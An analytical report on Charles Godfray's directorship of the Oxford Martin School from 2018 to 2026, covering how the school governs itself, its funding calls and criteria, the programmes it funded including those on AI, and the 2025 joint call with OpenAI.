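# Charles Godfray as director of the Oxford Martin School, 2018 to 2026

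## How Godfray became director

Sir Charles Godfray is a population biologist who has directed the Oxford Martin School, a research unit of the University of Oxford, since 1 February 2018. The school pays teams of academics from different disciplines to work together on large global problems, including food supply, climate change, infectious disease and the effects of new technology. It calls each team a programme, and it had supported more than 100 by its twentieth anniversary, according to the school's *20 Years of Impact* (2025). In 2023 it announced a programme on AI governance, meaning the rules, institutions and agreements that steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. How much of the school's interest in AI is due to Godfray depends partly on how much power its director has and on what the university wanted when it chose him.

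### The founder and the gift

James Martin (1933-2013) studied physics at Oxford in the 1950s and made his fortune writing, lecturing and consulting on information technology. His best-known book, *The Wired Society* (1978), described how computers and telecommunications would change daily life, and the Oxford Martin School's *Dr James Martin* credits him with foreseeing rolling news, mobile phones and online dating. In June 2005 he gave Oxford £60 million, then about $100 million, according to Guinnessy's *Oxford tackles the future* (2005), a news item in *Physics Today*. The Oxford Martin School also put its founding endowment at $100 million in a later notice about its fundraising, and says the gift was the largest in Oxford's history.

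The university invests the endowment and spends the return. CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, reported in 2005 that the school would have £3 million a year indefinitely, or 5% of Martin's gift. In 2009, Martin offered to match up to $50 million in new donations. The offer ran for a year during the financial crisis, and 30 donors gave the full $50 million. The resulting $100 million funded 19 projects on subjects ranging from vaccine design to the future of cities.

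Martin thought that university researchers had become too specialised, and he wanted them to work across disciplines on what he called humanity's biggest problems. He was thinking of catastrophe as well as progress, and The Independent quoted him in 2005 on "risks and problems which could threaten the future of humanity itself". The school expresses the same concern today in its *About Us*, writing that people now have the power to destroy the possibilities of future generations and also the means to improve lives everywhere. It asks that its research be excellent, address an issue of global significance, lead to a practical result and be work that could not have gone ahead without the school's support.

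The Oxford Martin School, then called the James Martin 21st Century School, had no central building at first. A university press officer told Guinnessy that it was "a virtual school in a way". Ian Goldin, the founding director, recalled in a farewell essay for the school that one of his first tasks was to find a temporary office.

### Who governs the school

The director leads the Oxford Martin School, but a Management Committee has formal authority over its strategy and money. According to the school's governance page, the committee has "executive responsibility for managing the overall strategy" and oversees research funding and the programmes' academic accountability. Most of the seats go with senior university offices: the pro-vice-chancellors for research and for innovation, and the heads of Oxford's four academic divisions (medical sciences; mathematical, physical and life sciences;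 social sciences; humanities). Sarah Whatmore, a professor of environment and public policy, is also a member. When Godfray got the job, she was head of the social sciences division and chaired the committee. Roger Goodman, her predecessor in both roles, had chaired it for a decade.

A director who wanted to move the school toward a new subject would therefore need these officers to agree, or at least not to object. The formal division of powers does not settle how far they defer to a director in practice. They have whole divisions to run, so they may well leave a good deal to the director, who does the job full time.

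The school also has an Advisory Council of outside figures with international experience. It has no executive power and meets once a year in Oxford. The Oxford Martin School's *Research insights and forward-looking discussions at Advisory Council meeting* (2017) describes one of these meetings. The director and the chair of the Management Committee reported on the year, six research teams presented their work, and members looked for connections between that work and their own organisations. The director then led a discussion of the school's future direction.

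### Goldin, Steiner and Cowley

Three people ran the school before Godfray, one of them on a temporary basis.

| | Term | Field | Post before (or alongside) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Goldin | 2006 to September 2016, founding director | Economics and development | Vice President of the World Bank |
| Achim Steiner | 1 September 2016 to 16 June 2017, director | Environment and development policy | Executive Director of the UN Environment Programme |
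| Steve Cowley | June 2017 to February 2018, acting director | Physics of nuclear fusion | President of Corpus Christi College, Oxford (a post he kept) |
| Sir Charles Godfray | From 1 February 2018, director | Population biology | Oxford professor and head of the school's food programme |

Accounts differ slightly on when Goldin became director. The Oxford Martin School, announcing Steiner's arrival in September 2016, wrote that Goldin had led it from its foundation in 2005, but the University of Oxford's *Professor Ian Goldin* says he was at the World Bank until 2006 and became director that year. Goldin had studied at Oxford but described himself as "essentially an outsider" there when he arrived. He built most of what his successors inherited. The Oxford Martin School's *Professor Ian Goldin* lists 45 research programmes in his decade and more than 500 academics from over 100 disciplines.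 The school reported in June 2016 that the university's Vice-Chancellor, Louise Richardson, had praised his "extraordinary drive, intellect and convening ability" at his last Advisory Council meeting.

Richardson chaired the panel that chose Steiner as the next director. It included the heads of Oxford's divisions and three outside advisers: Julia Marton-Lefèvre, a former head of the International Union for Conservation of Nature; the astronomer Martin Rees; and the economist Nicholas Stern. All three had served on the school's Commission for Future Generations, which Goldin set up to study short-term thinking in politics and business. In the school's February 2016 announcement, Richardson said that Steiner's success in bringing together researchers and "stakeholders on significant global issues" had deeply impressed the panel. Steiner had led the UN Environment Programme for ten years, and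 before that the conservation union and the secretariat of the World Commission on Dams.

Steiner took up the post as full director, not interim director, according to the Oxford Martin School's notice of September 2016, and he spoke then of leading the school into its second decade. Seven and a half months later, on 19 April 2017, the school announced that he would leave to run the United Nations Development Programme, an agency with a budget of $5 billion and work in some 170 countries and territories. Goodman, quoted in the Oxford Martin School's announcement (2017), was sorry to lose him and proud of where he was going. Steiner listed the implications of artificial intelligence, the future of work and disease epidemics among the questions he had learned about at Oxford, so AI was already on the school's agenda in the year before Godfray took over.

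The university needed an interim director quickly, and on 26 May 2017 it named Cowley, who had run the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority from 2009 to 2016 and had just finished two terms on the Prime Minister's Council for Science and Technology. In the Oxford Martin School's announcement that month, Goodman cited Cowley's long experience of connecting research with public policy and, more unusually, his college post. Goodman thought that Cowley, as President of Corpus Christi, could bring the school's teams closer to the rest of the university. Steiner said that the school's work could continue during the search for a permanent director. Because Cowley kept his college post, Sir John Beddington, the school's Senior Adviser and a former Chief Scientific Adviser to the British government, agreed to spend more time at the school until the search ended.

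### The appointment of January 2018

The university announced its choice on 16 January 2018, seven months after Steiner's departure. In the Oxford Martin School's announcement (2018), Richardson called Godfray an exceptional scientist with a record of "ensuring the impact of his research on the world beyond the academy", and tied this to what Martin had wanted. Whatmore, speaking for the Management Committee, cited the breadth of his research and his years of turning research into policy. She had seen some of that work up close as a member of the government advisory council he chaired.

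Godfray said the school's work had "never felt more urgent or compelling", but that the school could fulfil Martin's vision only if its research had "an impact beyond academia". His one example was impact through "those who set government policies around the world".

The wording of the announcement is weak evidence, because appointment notices tend to reuse the same phrases. Steiner had also called Martin's vision "urgent and compelling" on accepting the job, and Cowley had been called "a perfect fit" for the school's aims before Whatmore called Godfray a perfect fit for the role. The university did single out a different strength in each director: Steiner's ability to convene people, Cowley's mixture of policy experience and college ties, and Godfray's record of getting science into government. Nobody quoted in the three announcements named a subject, AI or otherwise, that the new director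 should build up.

### The record behind the choice

Godfray studies how insect populations grow, shrink and respond to control, with uses in farming and against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. His University of Oxford departmental page, *Professor Sir Charles Godfray, FRS*, also lists an interest in "the interplay of science and policy", especially on the environment and food. His interest in policy is the one relevant to the directorship, and it had taken up much of his time for years.

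Its largest product was a report for Foresight, the British government's programme of studies on long-term problems. The Government Office for Science's *The Future of Food and Farming* (2011) examined how the world could feed nine billion people healthily and sustainably by mid-century. Godfray led the expert group that oversaw the technical work. About 400 specialists and other interested parties from some 35 countries took part, according to *DFID research*, a government notice on the report's publication. The government's summary, *The future of food and farming*, gives the main conclusions: hunger could get worse, the food system was using up resources faster than nature replaced them, no single remedy would do, and action was needed on everything from what people eat to what they throw away. Beddington, who later helped keep the school running during the search for a director, was head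 of Foresight at the time. The announcement of Godfray's appointment does not connect Beddington with the choice.

Godfray also chaired the Science Advisory Council of Defra, the British environment department, from 2015 to 2021, according to the government's biographical page *Professor Sir Charles Godfray*. He was therefore an official government adviser for roughly his first three years as director. He received a knighthood in 2017 for services to research and to scientific advice.

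*Tackling the challenges of the 21st century*, an Oxford Martin School brochure from Goldin's time, lists Godfray as director of the school's Programme on the Future of Food, which worked on supply, demand and governance in the global food system. He continued to lead the programme after he became director of the school.

He had also founded the Oxford Martin Restatements with Angela McLean, a mathematical biologist who co-directed the school's institute on emerging infections. These are short, neutral summaries of the scientific evidence on disputed policy questions. The name comes from American legal restatements, in which lawyers and judges set out the agreed principles of an area of law with notes on the cases behind them. Adlen, who managed the series, explained the method in *Badgers, bees, beams, floods, and hormones* (2019). A group of scientists with differing views summarises the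 peer-reviewed literature in a list of numbered statements, backed by an annotated bibliography, and grades the evidence for each statement. The group then consults academics, practitioners and policymakers, and sends the paper to a journal for ordinary peer review.

The grades are much of what makes the restatements useful. In the restatement on chemicals that disrupt hormones in wildlife, one grade marked evidence so substantial that further research was unlikely to change the consensus, a lower one marked evidence that new findings might overturn, and another marked expert opinion drawn from related substances or general principles. Adlen gives the example of PCBs, a class of industrial chemical. There is strong evidence that they are behind the severe decline in reproduction among some killer whale populations, while scientists know far less about what mixtures of chemicals do to animals.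 A minister's adviser with no training in toxicology can see the difference at once. The other restatements published by 2019 dealt with bovine tuberculosis, neonicotinoid pesticides and pollinators, natural flood management, and low doses of ionising radiation.

A restatement makes no recommendations. Adlen contrasts the "honest broker", who sets out what the evidence supports, with the science advocate, who argues for a course of action, and notes that many of the school's policy papers do the latter. Godfray's remark about reaching those who set policy was thus based on an existing practice in which scientists supply the evidence and officials make the choice.

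It is harder to tell whether the series changed any decisions. Adlen reports that senior civil servants had asked for restatements and that ministers had cited them in Parliament. McLean told the Advisory Council much the same at the end of Godfray's first year, as the Oxford Martin School recorded in *Research teams present ambitions and impact to School's Advisory Council* (2018). Both women were describing their own project. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, was less closely involved, though it published several of the restatements in its journals. It uses them as the model case of transparency in its *Principles* for summarising evidence, but this praise concerns their method, not their effect on policy.

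### Four backgrounds, none of them in AI

Goldin and Steiner came to the school from top posts at large international organisations. Cowley and Godfray were working scientists, both Fellows of the Royal Society, whose public experience lay mainly in advising or serving the British government. Godfray was the only one of the four whose appointment notice or biography shows him leading one of the school's programmes before becoming director. The university therefore chose someone who already knew how the school funded research and what it expected in return.

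None of the four came from AI research. Martin, the donor, had a career in computing. A director's own field may be a poor guide to what the school studies. Under Goldin, an economist, the school housed a programme on the impacts of future technology, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which covered artificial intelligence among other subjects. The school's brochure from those years lists Bostrom's programme directly after Godfray's work on food.

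Godfray has held the post longer than anyone except Goldin. The Oxford Martin School still named him as director on 7 October 2026, when it launched four new programmes. No successor or end date for his term appears to have been publicly announced.

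## How the school decides what to fund

The four programmes that Godfray welcomed in October 2026 had won what the Oxford Martin School called a "year-long open competition". The school holds this funding call about once a year for academics at Oxford. A director who wanted more work on a particular subject could try to influence the call when the school picks a theme, words the criteria, draws up the shortlist or makes the awards.

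### From two pages to a programme

The current round closes at 1 pm on 27 January 2027. Teams can ask for between £250,000 and £1 million over two to five years, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Opportunities for research funding*. They first submit an expression of interest, of at most two pages and 1,200 words, which sets out the programme's aim, what is new about it and how it would change something outside the university if it succeeded. They must also explain why the school should pay for it rather than a traditional funder, and how the work would continue once the school's money ran out.

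The Management Committee then picks a limited number of teams to write full proposals. According to *Oxford Martin School*, a notice from Oxford's Faculty of Law to its researchers, the school will ask for full proposals in mid-March 2027 and wants them by mid-May. It hopes to decide by the end of June, so that teams can start in Michaelmas, Oxford's autumn term. In earlier rounds, the school asked for only a rough cost estimate in the first bid and left the detailed plan, the timetable and the full team for the second.

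Every bid needs at least two applicants, from more than one department, and their contracts must outlast the project. The school prefers teams that span Oxford's academic divisions but does not require this. It expects to pay for 5 to 20% of each applicant's time, because it wants them to take a real part in the programme and in the life of the school. It does not fund research outside Oxford.

In the round that ended in 2025, the school chose four programmes from more than 60 ideas, or fewer than one in 15 (Oxford Martin School, 2025). It does not appear to have published the size of that year's shortlist. For the 2018 round, it expected about eight full proposals and three or four awards, according to *A Call for Expressions of Interest*, a notice from TORCH, Oxford's humanities research centre. If the 2025 shortlist was about as long, the committee rejected about 50 ideas at the first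 stage, based on two pages each, and then funded about half of the remaining teams.

### The four criteria

The school judges bids on scale, excellence, impact and additionality. To meet the scale criterion, a project must address a contemporary challenge of global significance. A study of a problem found only in one English county would fail unless the team could show that the findings mattered elsewhere.

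Excellence means research of the highest international standard, by people with a record of expertise and leadership in the field. This excludes campaigns, even worthy ones, and the roll-out of proven techniques where there is nothing left to find out.

To meet the impact criterion, a team has to show how its research would make a major positive difference beyond academia. The school wants policymakers or practitioners to use the results. Basic science that only other scientists are likely to use does not qualify. In 2018 the school asked for projects that went beyond "merely elucidating a problem", although it accepted that a team might get no further than a proof of concept before the grant ended.

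Additionality is the least familiar of the four. Applicants must say what is novel about their research and why this school, and not another funder, should support it. An excellent proposal for a malaria vaccine could fail here if a research council or a medical charity would readily pay for it. A subject can also lose its claim on the school's money while remaining just as important, because other funders have started to pay for it. This is especially likely in a fast-growing field such as AI.

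The school has not published weights for the criteria or said whether great strength on one can make up for weakness on another. The published criteria have hardly changed since 2018, when the school used the same four in the first funding call of Godfray's directorship, though the range of subjects has changed a good deal.

### From set themes to open calls

The last call before Godfray became director closed on 28 February 2017, under Steiner. TORCH listed its themes as "Digital / AI Horizons", the move to a post-carbon society, zoonoses (diseases that pass from animals to people) and pandemics, and African futures. The school held an open meeting on each theme, where academics could try out ideas and find collaborators. It also favoured teams that could bring in matching money from elsewhere, which tends to help subjects that already attract donors.

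The first call for proposals under Godfray closed on 5 November 2018, nine months after he started. Its theme was "Innovating for a Sustainable Future", and each project had to explore connections between at least two of the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which range from ending hunger to building peaceful societies. AI was no longer a theme, though a team could presumably have proposed work on AI and one or more of the goals. Teams had to give details of matching funds only if they had any. The theme was close to Godfray's interests in food and the environment, but it was also widely discussed at the time, and nothing on the public record shows that he chose it.

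By the 2022/23 round, the school was asking for both new inventions and ways to get inventions into use. The Oxford Martin School's *Funding applications open for innovations to overcome major contemporary challenges* (2022) defined innovation broadly, as putting a new idea, method or device into practice. Teams could study economic, cultural, social or legal barriers to use, or barriers in how institutions govern a technology.

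The school stopped setting themes the following year. "Unlike previous calls, we are not specifying a theme," it told applicants in the 2023/24 edition of its *Research funding*. Jean-Charles Buffet, the school's Research and Programmes Manager, announced the change in the school's *Funding applications open for solutions-focused research impacting future generations* (2023). He said that the school would now consider any project that addressed its mission, but gave no reason for the change. Godfray does not appear to have commented publicly on the decision.

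| Round | Bids due | Theme | Money per programme | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016/17 (before Godfray) | 28 February 2017 | AI and digital technology; post-carbon society; zoonoses and pandemics; African futures | Up to £1 million | 2 to 5 years |
| 2018/19 | 5 November 2018 | Innovating for a sustainable future | Up to £1 million | 2 to 5 years |
| 2022/23 | 30 January 2023 | Innovations and barriers to them | £100,000 to £1 million | 1 to 5 years |
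| 2023/24 | 19 February 2024 | None | £100,000 to £1 million | 1 to 5 years |
| 2024/25 | 24 February 2025 | None | £100,000 to £1 million | 1 to 5 years |
| 2025/26, extra call | 19 January 2026 | Generative AI | £1 million, half from OpenAI | Not given |
| 2026/27 | 27 January 2027 | None | £250,000 to £1 million | 2 to 5 years |

A funder steers research most openly by setting a theme, which is public and limits the subjects that can win before anyone applies. In an open call, academics propose the subjects. A director who wants more research on AI must then hope for good bids, encourage colleagues to write them, or argue for them in committee, and outsiders cannot see any of this.

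Dropping the theme took away one of the director's formal powers but left more room for informal influence. When 60 bids arrive on 60 subjects, more than four will probably meet the criteria, and there is no formula for ranking a programme on prisons against one on medicine shortages. The people deciding have to use their judgement, and a persuasive director who knows all the bids could sway them considerably.

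Outside money can also bring a theme back. On 19 September 2025 the University of Oxford (2025) announced that it would give all staff and students access to ChatGPT Edu, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for universities, and mentioned plans for a research programme that the school and OpenAI would fund jointly. The call for proposals followed within months, in addition to the regular round. Oxford's Faculty of Law, in *Oxford Martin School funding call*, described it as an "extraordinary" call offering £1 million for one programme on the impact of generative AI, with OpenAI and the school each paying half. The winners would also get credits for OpenAI's models and funding for computing power. This is the clearest case since 2017 of the school specifically requesting work on AI. It is weak evidence of Godfray's own priorities, because the call was part of a partnership between OpenAI and the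 whole university.

### Godfray on choosing projects

Godfray has discussed the school's funding choices only in general terms. The two most informative statements are on undated university web pages. Both pages describe him as director, so they date from 2018 or later.

In an interview on the University of Oxford's research website, Godfray called "intellectual adventurousness" a key criterion, by which he meant backing ideas "that are difficult to fund through other routes". He said research across traditional subject boundaries is still very hard to fund, even though everyone agrees that many problems need it. He guessed that about a third of the school's work concerned the environment. The interview was mostly about food and climate, and AI did not come up.

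The other statement comes from *No wonder he relaxes with wasps*, a University of Oxford profile by Sarah Whitebloom. Godfray told her that the school supports ambitious projects with "a plausible pathway to making a real difference", and credited this mission to James Martin. Then he laughed and said, "We don't mind heroic failures but we don't want any dismal failures." He did not define either kind, but he may have meant that a bold idea that turns out to be wrong is a respectable result, while a timid or badly run project is not.

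He has revealed less in his more recent comments. For the school's twentieth anniversary, on 3 October 2025, it quoted him on "unprecedented geopolitical challenges" and on the worry that the world might be going backwards on some of its most pressing problems, but he didn't name those problems. The school's *Research with impact*, a page of success stories from about the same time, includes a line attributed to him about backing "high-risk, high-reward research". A year later he called the four new programmes "wonderfully exciting and diverse".

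These remarks fit the written criteria fairly well. Intellectual adventurousness is not one of the four, but Godfray's explanation of it is close to additionality, and the school's recent calls have asked for "adventurous" ideas. His "plausible pathway" is a looser standard than the school's official request for a "clear" and "feasible" pathway to impact, because a pathway can be plausible without being clear. The criteria don't mention failure, so an applicant who had read only the call might not know that Godfray was relaxed about it.

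In the statements, Godfray describes the sort of project he likes without favouring any subject. A team working on AI could fit that description as easily as a team working on soil.

### Risk and the pathway to impact

The Oxford Martin School's *Call for high-risk, high-reward research ideas in 2024/25 funding round* (2024) asks for high risk in its title, and a few lines down Buffet repeats the demand for a clear route to results. The two demands seem to conflict, because a team that can already show who will use its findings, and how, often has unsurprising findings to offer.

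The school does not discuss the problem directly, but the wording of its calls suggests an answer. It asks for evidence that policymakers or practitioners will take up the results of a project "if successful". On this reading, a project can fail because the research does not work or because nobody uses the results. The school accepts the first risk and asks applicants to reduce the second. The expected benefit is roughly the chance that the research works, times the chance that someone then uses it, times the good it would do. If two projects are equally likely to find users, one with a one-in-ten chance of working is a better bet than one that is certain to work only if it would do more than ten times as much good.

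The answer works well for laboratory science but less well for policy research. One of the 2026 winners is looking for safer antifungal drugs in microscopic animals. The search may well fail, but it is easy to see who would want such a drug. A team funded in 2025 intends to evaluate alternatives to prison and will very likely learn something, but a government may not act on the findings, and the school wants a clear pathway to such action. Applicants who already know the right officials will find that section of the form much easier to write.

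Under the 2024/25 edition of the Oxford Martin School's *Research funding*, a team could ask for as little as £100,000 for one year. The school has since raised the minimum to £250,000 and two years. This gives each programme a better chance to produce something, but a small, short grant is the cheapest way to test an unlikely idea. Failures now cost more, which may make the committee more careful about which risks it takes.

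It is hard to tell how much failure the school tolerates in practice. A funder that backs long shots should have quite a few failed programmes, but the school does not appear to have published an account of any. It does publicise its successes, such as evidence that helped persuade countries to ban international trade in saiga antelope horn.

### The honest broker lecture

Godfray has been more specific about what researchers should do once they have results. On 17 February 2022 he gave a public lecture at Green Templeton College, Oxford, the last in a series on science and the media. The abstract, in the college's *What does it mean to be an honest broker?*, pairs two popular demands, that ministers should follow the science and that unelected scientists should not run the country. He borrowed a set of roles from Roger Pielke, an American political scientist. They include the honest broker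 and the advocate, whom Adlen had also contrasted, as well as the pure scientist, who does research and leaves policy alone, and the arbiter, who answers officials' factual questions.

In *What does it mean to be an honest broker?*, the medical student Isabelle Rocroi reports that Godfray saw neutrality on policy, and openness about how hard it is to achieve, as the most important traits of an honest broker. His main example was the school's restatement of the evidence on tuberculosis in cattle, which badgers help to spread. A large trial had found that culling badgers moderately reduced the disease in the culled areas but slightly increased it around them, probably because disturbed badgers moved away and carried the infection with them. Both sides of the culling debate have since used the restatement, supporters to argue that culling works and opponents to argue that it achieves little.

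Critics worry that politicians will pick out the parts of a restatement that suit them. According to the *Green Templeton Lectures 2022 report* (Bratton and Koder, 2022), Godfray replied that there was little sign of this so far and that anyone who quoted a restatement out of context would be easy to catch. But in the badger example each camp seems to have taken the half of the evidence it wanted, which makes his reply less reassuring. He conceded that restatements take a long time to write, are hard to keep up to date and work only for narrow questions. A group can usefully summarise how neonicotinoids affect bees, for example, but not the use of insecticides in farming as a whole.

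He also warned of "cryptoadvocacy", in which a person or organisation poses as an honest broker while pushing a policy, sometimes without realising it. For this reason, he said, the school takes no money for restatements from parties with a stake in the question. Three and a half years later the university announced the plan for OpenAI to pay half the cost of a programme on the effects of generative AI, in which OpenAI has a very large stake. The school broke none of its rules, because Godfray had been speaking of restatements, and the school does not ask its research programmes to be neutral. But his concern that such money might appear to compromise the school's neutrality applies as much to research on AI as to restatements.

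He also thought "follow the science" was a poor slogan, because scientists and officials work out together what the evidence means for policy. If so, a good pathway to impact involves the people who will use the research from early on, rather than just sending them the results. He cautioned experts against "epistemic creep", or making pronouncements outside their own field, and admitted that he often found it hard to resist. The director of a school that covers everything from prisons to AI must often be tempted to do this.

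### Who makes the decision

Godfray says "we" when he talks about choosing projects, but it is not clear whom he includes. The Management Committee considers the expressions of interest and draws up the shortlist. The school's call documents for 2023/24 and 2024/25 do not say who makes the final decisions, only that "it is hoped that final decisions will be made in June". The committee probably makes them too, since it oversees research funding. The Oxford Martin School's governance page does not list the director among the committee's members. He may attend its meetings, recommend bids or rank them beforehand, but the school has not published an account of his part. The call documents also do not say whether outside experts review the full proposals.

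Staff are involved before the committee sees an application. The Faculty of Law encourages applicants to discuss their project with Buffet before they submit it. These discussions can improve a bid or stop it from being submitted. In 2019 Ella Adlen, who also managed the restatements, coordinated new applications, according to the Oxford Martin Programme on the Future of Food's *The Oxford Martin School* (2019).

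The school keeps expressions of interest in strict confidence, which is normal and protects people's ideas, so nobody outside the school can count the AI bids in each round and compare their success rate with that of other bids. If the school funds more work on AI than it used to, the reason could be that its leaders prefer the subject or that more Oxford academics now work on AI and apply.

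## The programmes started under Godfray

The school announces the winning bids but does not disclose the losing ones. Between April 2019 and October 2026 it announced 29 new programmes, including four short projects it called initiatives, in eight rounds. It does not appear to have announced a round in 2018, Godfray's first year. A programme on misinformation about science started around then, but the Oxford Martin School (2017) had announced it while Cowley was acting director.

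### Eight rounds

In the early rounds, the winners followed the theme of the call. The four teams announced in 2019 had all responded to the call on the Sustainable Development Goals, and three of them worked on environmental problems (Oxford Martin School, 2019). The next call was for new technologies, and the winners included a plan to repair injured brains with 3D-printed tissue (Oxford Martin School, *Five new programmes will explore technological solutions to global challenges*, 2020). The pandemic then led to a rapid round of short projects on recovery, two of which extended existing programmes (Oxford Martin School, *Four new initiatives launched to support ‘Building Back Better’ from COVID-19*, 2021). The summer 2021 call was about severe global shocks, and the war in Ukraine had become another such shock by the time Godfray welcomed the two winners (Oxford Martin School, *‘Managing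 Future Shocks’ in focus for two new research programmes*, 2022).

AI first appears in the Oxford Martin School's *New programmes to focus on challenges of Net Zero* (2023), alongside climate law and a scheme to recover metals from volcanic plumes. It appears again in the School's *New programmes focus on AI threats, ‘second-life’ EV batteries* (2024).

The table groups programmes by the problem each is meant to solve, as the school described it at launch, regardless of the tools it uses. A programme that uses machine learning to identify resistant bacteria therefore counts under health, as does the 2025 programme on medicine shortages, which will use AI to forecast demand. Environment includes climate, energy, pollution and natural resources.

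| Announced | Environment | Health | AI and other technology | Society and economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Plastics; cooling; resources shared across borders | | | Informal (self-built) cities |
| June 2020 | Monitoring ocean ecosystems | Brain repair; epilepsy; antibiotic resistance tests | Ethical web and data architecture | |
| April 2021 (short initiatives) | Net zero recovery; energy needs | Vaccine misinformation | | Regional levelling-up |
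| May 2022 | | | | Systemic resilience; changing global orders |
| September 2023 | Natural resources (metals); climate policy | | AI governance | |
| September 2024 | Battery reuse | Digital pandemic tools | AI threat detection | |
| October 2025 | | Climate and child health; allocation of medicines | Forecasting technological change | Decarceration (alternatives to prison) |
| October 2026 | Electrification; geological hydrogen | Safer antifungals; immune ageing | | |
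| Total | 11 | 9 | 4 | 5 |

Two of the 29 programmes are mainly about AI, and a third, on forecasting technological change, covers AI along with renewable energy and other technologies. All three are among the 14 announced since 2023, but none announced in 2026 was about AI. The numbers are small, and one more programme mainly about AI would have raised AI's share since 2023 from 14% to 21%. The count leaves out the programme that the school planned to fund jointly with OpenAI.

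The Oxford Martin School's *Programmes* listed 30 current programmes in May 2025, many of them older than Godfray's directorship. Sorted the same way, 11 were on the environment: the Agile Initiative, batteries, biodiversity, climate policy, cooling, food, food sustainability, natural resources, oceans, plastics and wildlife trade. Five were on health: brain repair, antibiotic resistance, digital pandemic tools, epilepsy and pandemic genomics. Five were on technology: the two AI programmes, cyber security, web and data architecture, and technological and economic change. The other nine were on society and the economy, including African governance and the future of work.

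Godfray's guess that about a third of the school's work concerns the environment was close. Environmental programmes made up 37% of the May 2025 list and 38% of the programmes announced under him. The boundaries between themes are loose, though. Climate and child health could as easily go under environment, and the Oxford Martin School's *Programmes*, when sorted by theme, puts both food and cooling under health.

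### The Future of Food

Godfray still leads the Oxford Martin Programme on the Future of Food, which mainly brings together people who already work on the subject. Its *Goals of the Programme* names the school as its funder and describes the programme as a focal point for food research across Oxford and a link between researchers and governments, companies and charities.

Larger sums for the research come from elsewhere. In an interview on the University of Oxford's page *Showing articles associated with Charles Godfray*, Godfray gives the example of a project on livestock, the environment and people, which the medical charity Wellcome funds. He runs it with Susan Jebb, a professor of diet and population health. The team measures the damage from different kinds of meat and dairy, and studies whether taxes, rules or persuasion could change what people eat. In June 2023 the Oxford Martin Programme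 on the Future of Food reported that another member, Peter Scarborough, would co-lead a £5.4 million national consortium on healthier diets.

The Oxford Martin School's *News* for the winter of 2021-22 reported findings from the school's food research, including that people in countries such as Britain and the United States could cut their food bills by up to a third by giving up meat or eating less of it. It also reported that governments could design a tax on meat that compensated poorer households and farmers. A third is the largest saving, and governments may be unwilling to introduce even a workable tax.

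In the same interview, Godfray said that ten billion people could not possibly eat as the rich world does now, and that people in rich countries must moderate what they eat. He also said that the university should supply unbiased information and let people make up their own minds. These positions are compatible, but saying that people should eat less meat makes it harder to be seen as an honest broker on the subject.

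### The Agile Initiative

In February 2022 the Natural Environment Research Council, the main public funder of environmental science in Britain, gave £10 million to set up the Agile Initiative at the school. This was the largest environmental grant of Godfray's directorship, and it did not come from a funding call. If the 14 programmes announced from 2023 to 2026 each received £1 million, together they cost £14 million.

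Agile tries to produce research in time for policy decisions. A minister may have to decide within a year, while a normal research project can take that long just to win a grant and hire staff. In Agile's "Sprints", policymakers help to choose an urgent question, and a team from several departments works on it with them for about 12 months. One of the first was on how to expand nature-based solutions, according to the University of Oxford's *Fast-paced research programme for environmental solutions wins £10 million official backing*. In another, the researchers worked with Natural Resources Wales, a public body, on managing the environment place by place. For 2026 Agile also funded some much smaller projects, each with a budget of up to £30,000 and three months to do the work, according to the Agile Initiative's *Science-to-policy projects (2026)*. One of these still drew on more than 60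 interviews for its report on how governments could buy greener goods.

It is less clear what these outputs changed. In the Agile Initiative's *Organising research differently*, Mark Hirons, who co-led the Welsh Sprint, calls Agile "an experiment in organising research differently" and says that the team is still learning how to evaluate such work. There is little time left to find out, as Energy Jobsearch's job advertisement *Project Manager (Agile Initiative)* describes Agile as entering its final year and offers a contract only until 30 January 2027.

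### How programmes end

The programme on the post-carbon transition ran from 2018 to 2023, almost entirely under Godfray, although its subject had been a theme of the last call before he arrived. According to the Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Post-Carbon Transition*, the team looked for "sensitive intervention points", places in the economy or politics where a small push might have a large effect. One example might be a subsidy that makes a clean technology slightly cheaper than a dirty one, because buyers would then switch without further help.

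The programme's best-known result is a forecast that moving to a decarbonised energy system by about 2050 would save the world at least $12 trillion, compared with continuing to use fossil fuels at current levels. If it is right, governments have been arguing about how to share the cost of a change that would save money overall. The forecast depends on clean technologies continuing to get cheaper.

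The work continued under other names. Oxford's Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment lists later papers on the same idea in *Post-carbon transition*. The Oxford Martin School reported that the university also put £2.2 million into Oxford Net Zero, a research network that built on the school's climate programmes.

The Oxford Martin School's *Former Programmes* list contains more than 50 programmes. By July 2026 it included all four from the 2019 round and four of the 30 that had been current in May 2025 (brain repair, biodiversity, cooling and plastics). The cooling and plastics programmes lasted at least six years, longer than the usual maximum of five, so they presumably found more money or made the first grant last.

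A former programme may still be thriving. The list of former programmes includes the Environmental Change Institute, which is still a large research centre at Oxford. *Ideas into action*, an Oxford Martin School report from Goldin's time, compared the school to a "kickstarter" and said many of its early programmes had become institutes with their own funding.

The epilepsy programme is the best recent example of a programme separating from the school. Its team, funded in 2020, develops portable headsets that record brain activity, for use in countries where many people with epilepsy never get a diagnosis. In February 2025 the Oxford Martin School (2025) announced that the programme had launched a research centre at Wolfson College, with support from the BAND Foundation. The school still listed epilepsy among its own programmes three months later, so the separation can be gradual or partial.

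Outside money also affects which subjects grow. Research councils and charities have paid for much of the school's work on the environment and health. Two former programmes, the Rockefeller Foundation's council on planetary health and a climate partnership with the conservation charity TNC, have a funder's name in their titles. A count of programmes doesn't show most of this, because Agile, with £10 million, counts the same as a team with a tenth as much.

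### Steiner's return

The school can also start a programme by bringing in someone to direct it. Achim Steiner, who led the school before Godfray's immediate predecessor, returned as a Senior Fellow on 12 January 2026 after eight years at the United Nations Development Programme, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Achim Steiner*. He directs a new programme, Security Futures, which was not among the winners of the 2026 competition. The school does not appear to have said who is funding it.

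Steiner thinks that governments define security too narrowly. They spent a record sum of more than $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2024, according to the Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on Security Futures*, but armies offer little protection against a pandemic or a failed harvest. He accepts that some countries face a real military threat. In the Oxford Martin School's *Rethinking security in an interconnected age* (2026), he said his team would compare national security strategies from around the world, look for gaps in them and write scenarios. The team will concentrate on climate, health and digital technology, including AI. He also wants to involve the public, especially young people, and plans a "Security Futures Lab" with partners on five continents, all within three years.

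### Godfray's own field

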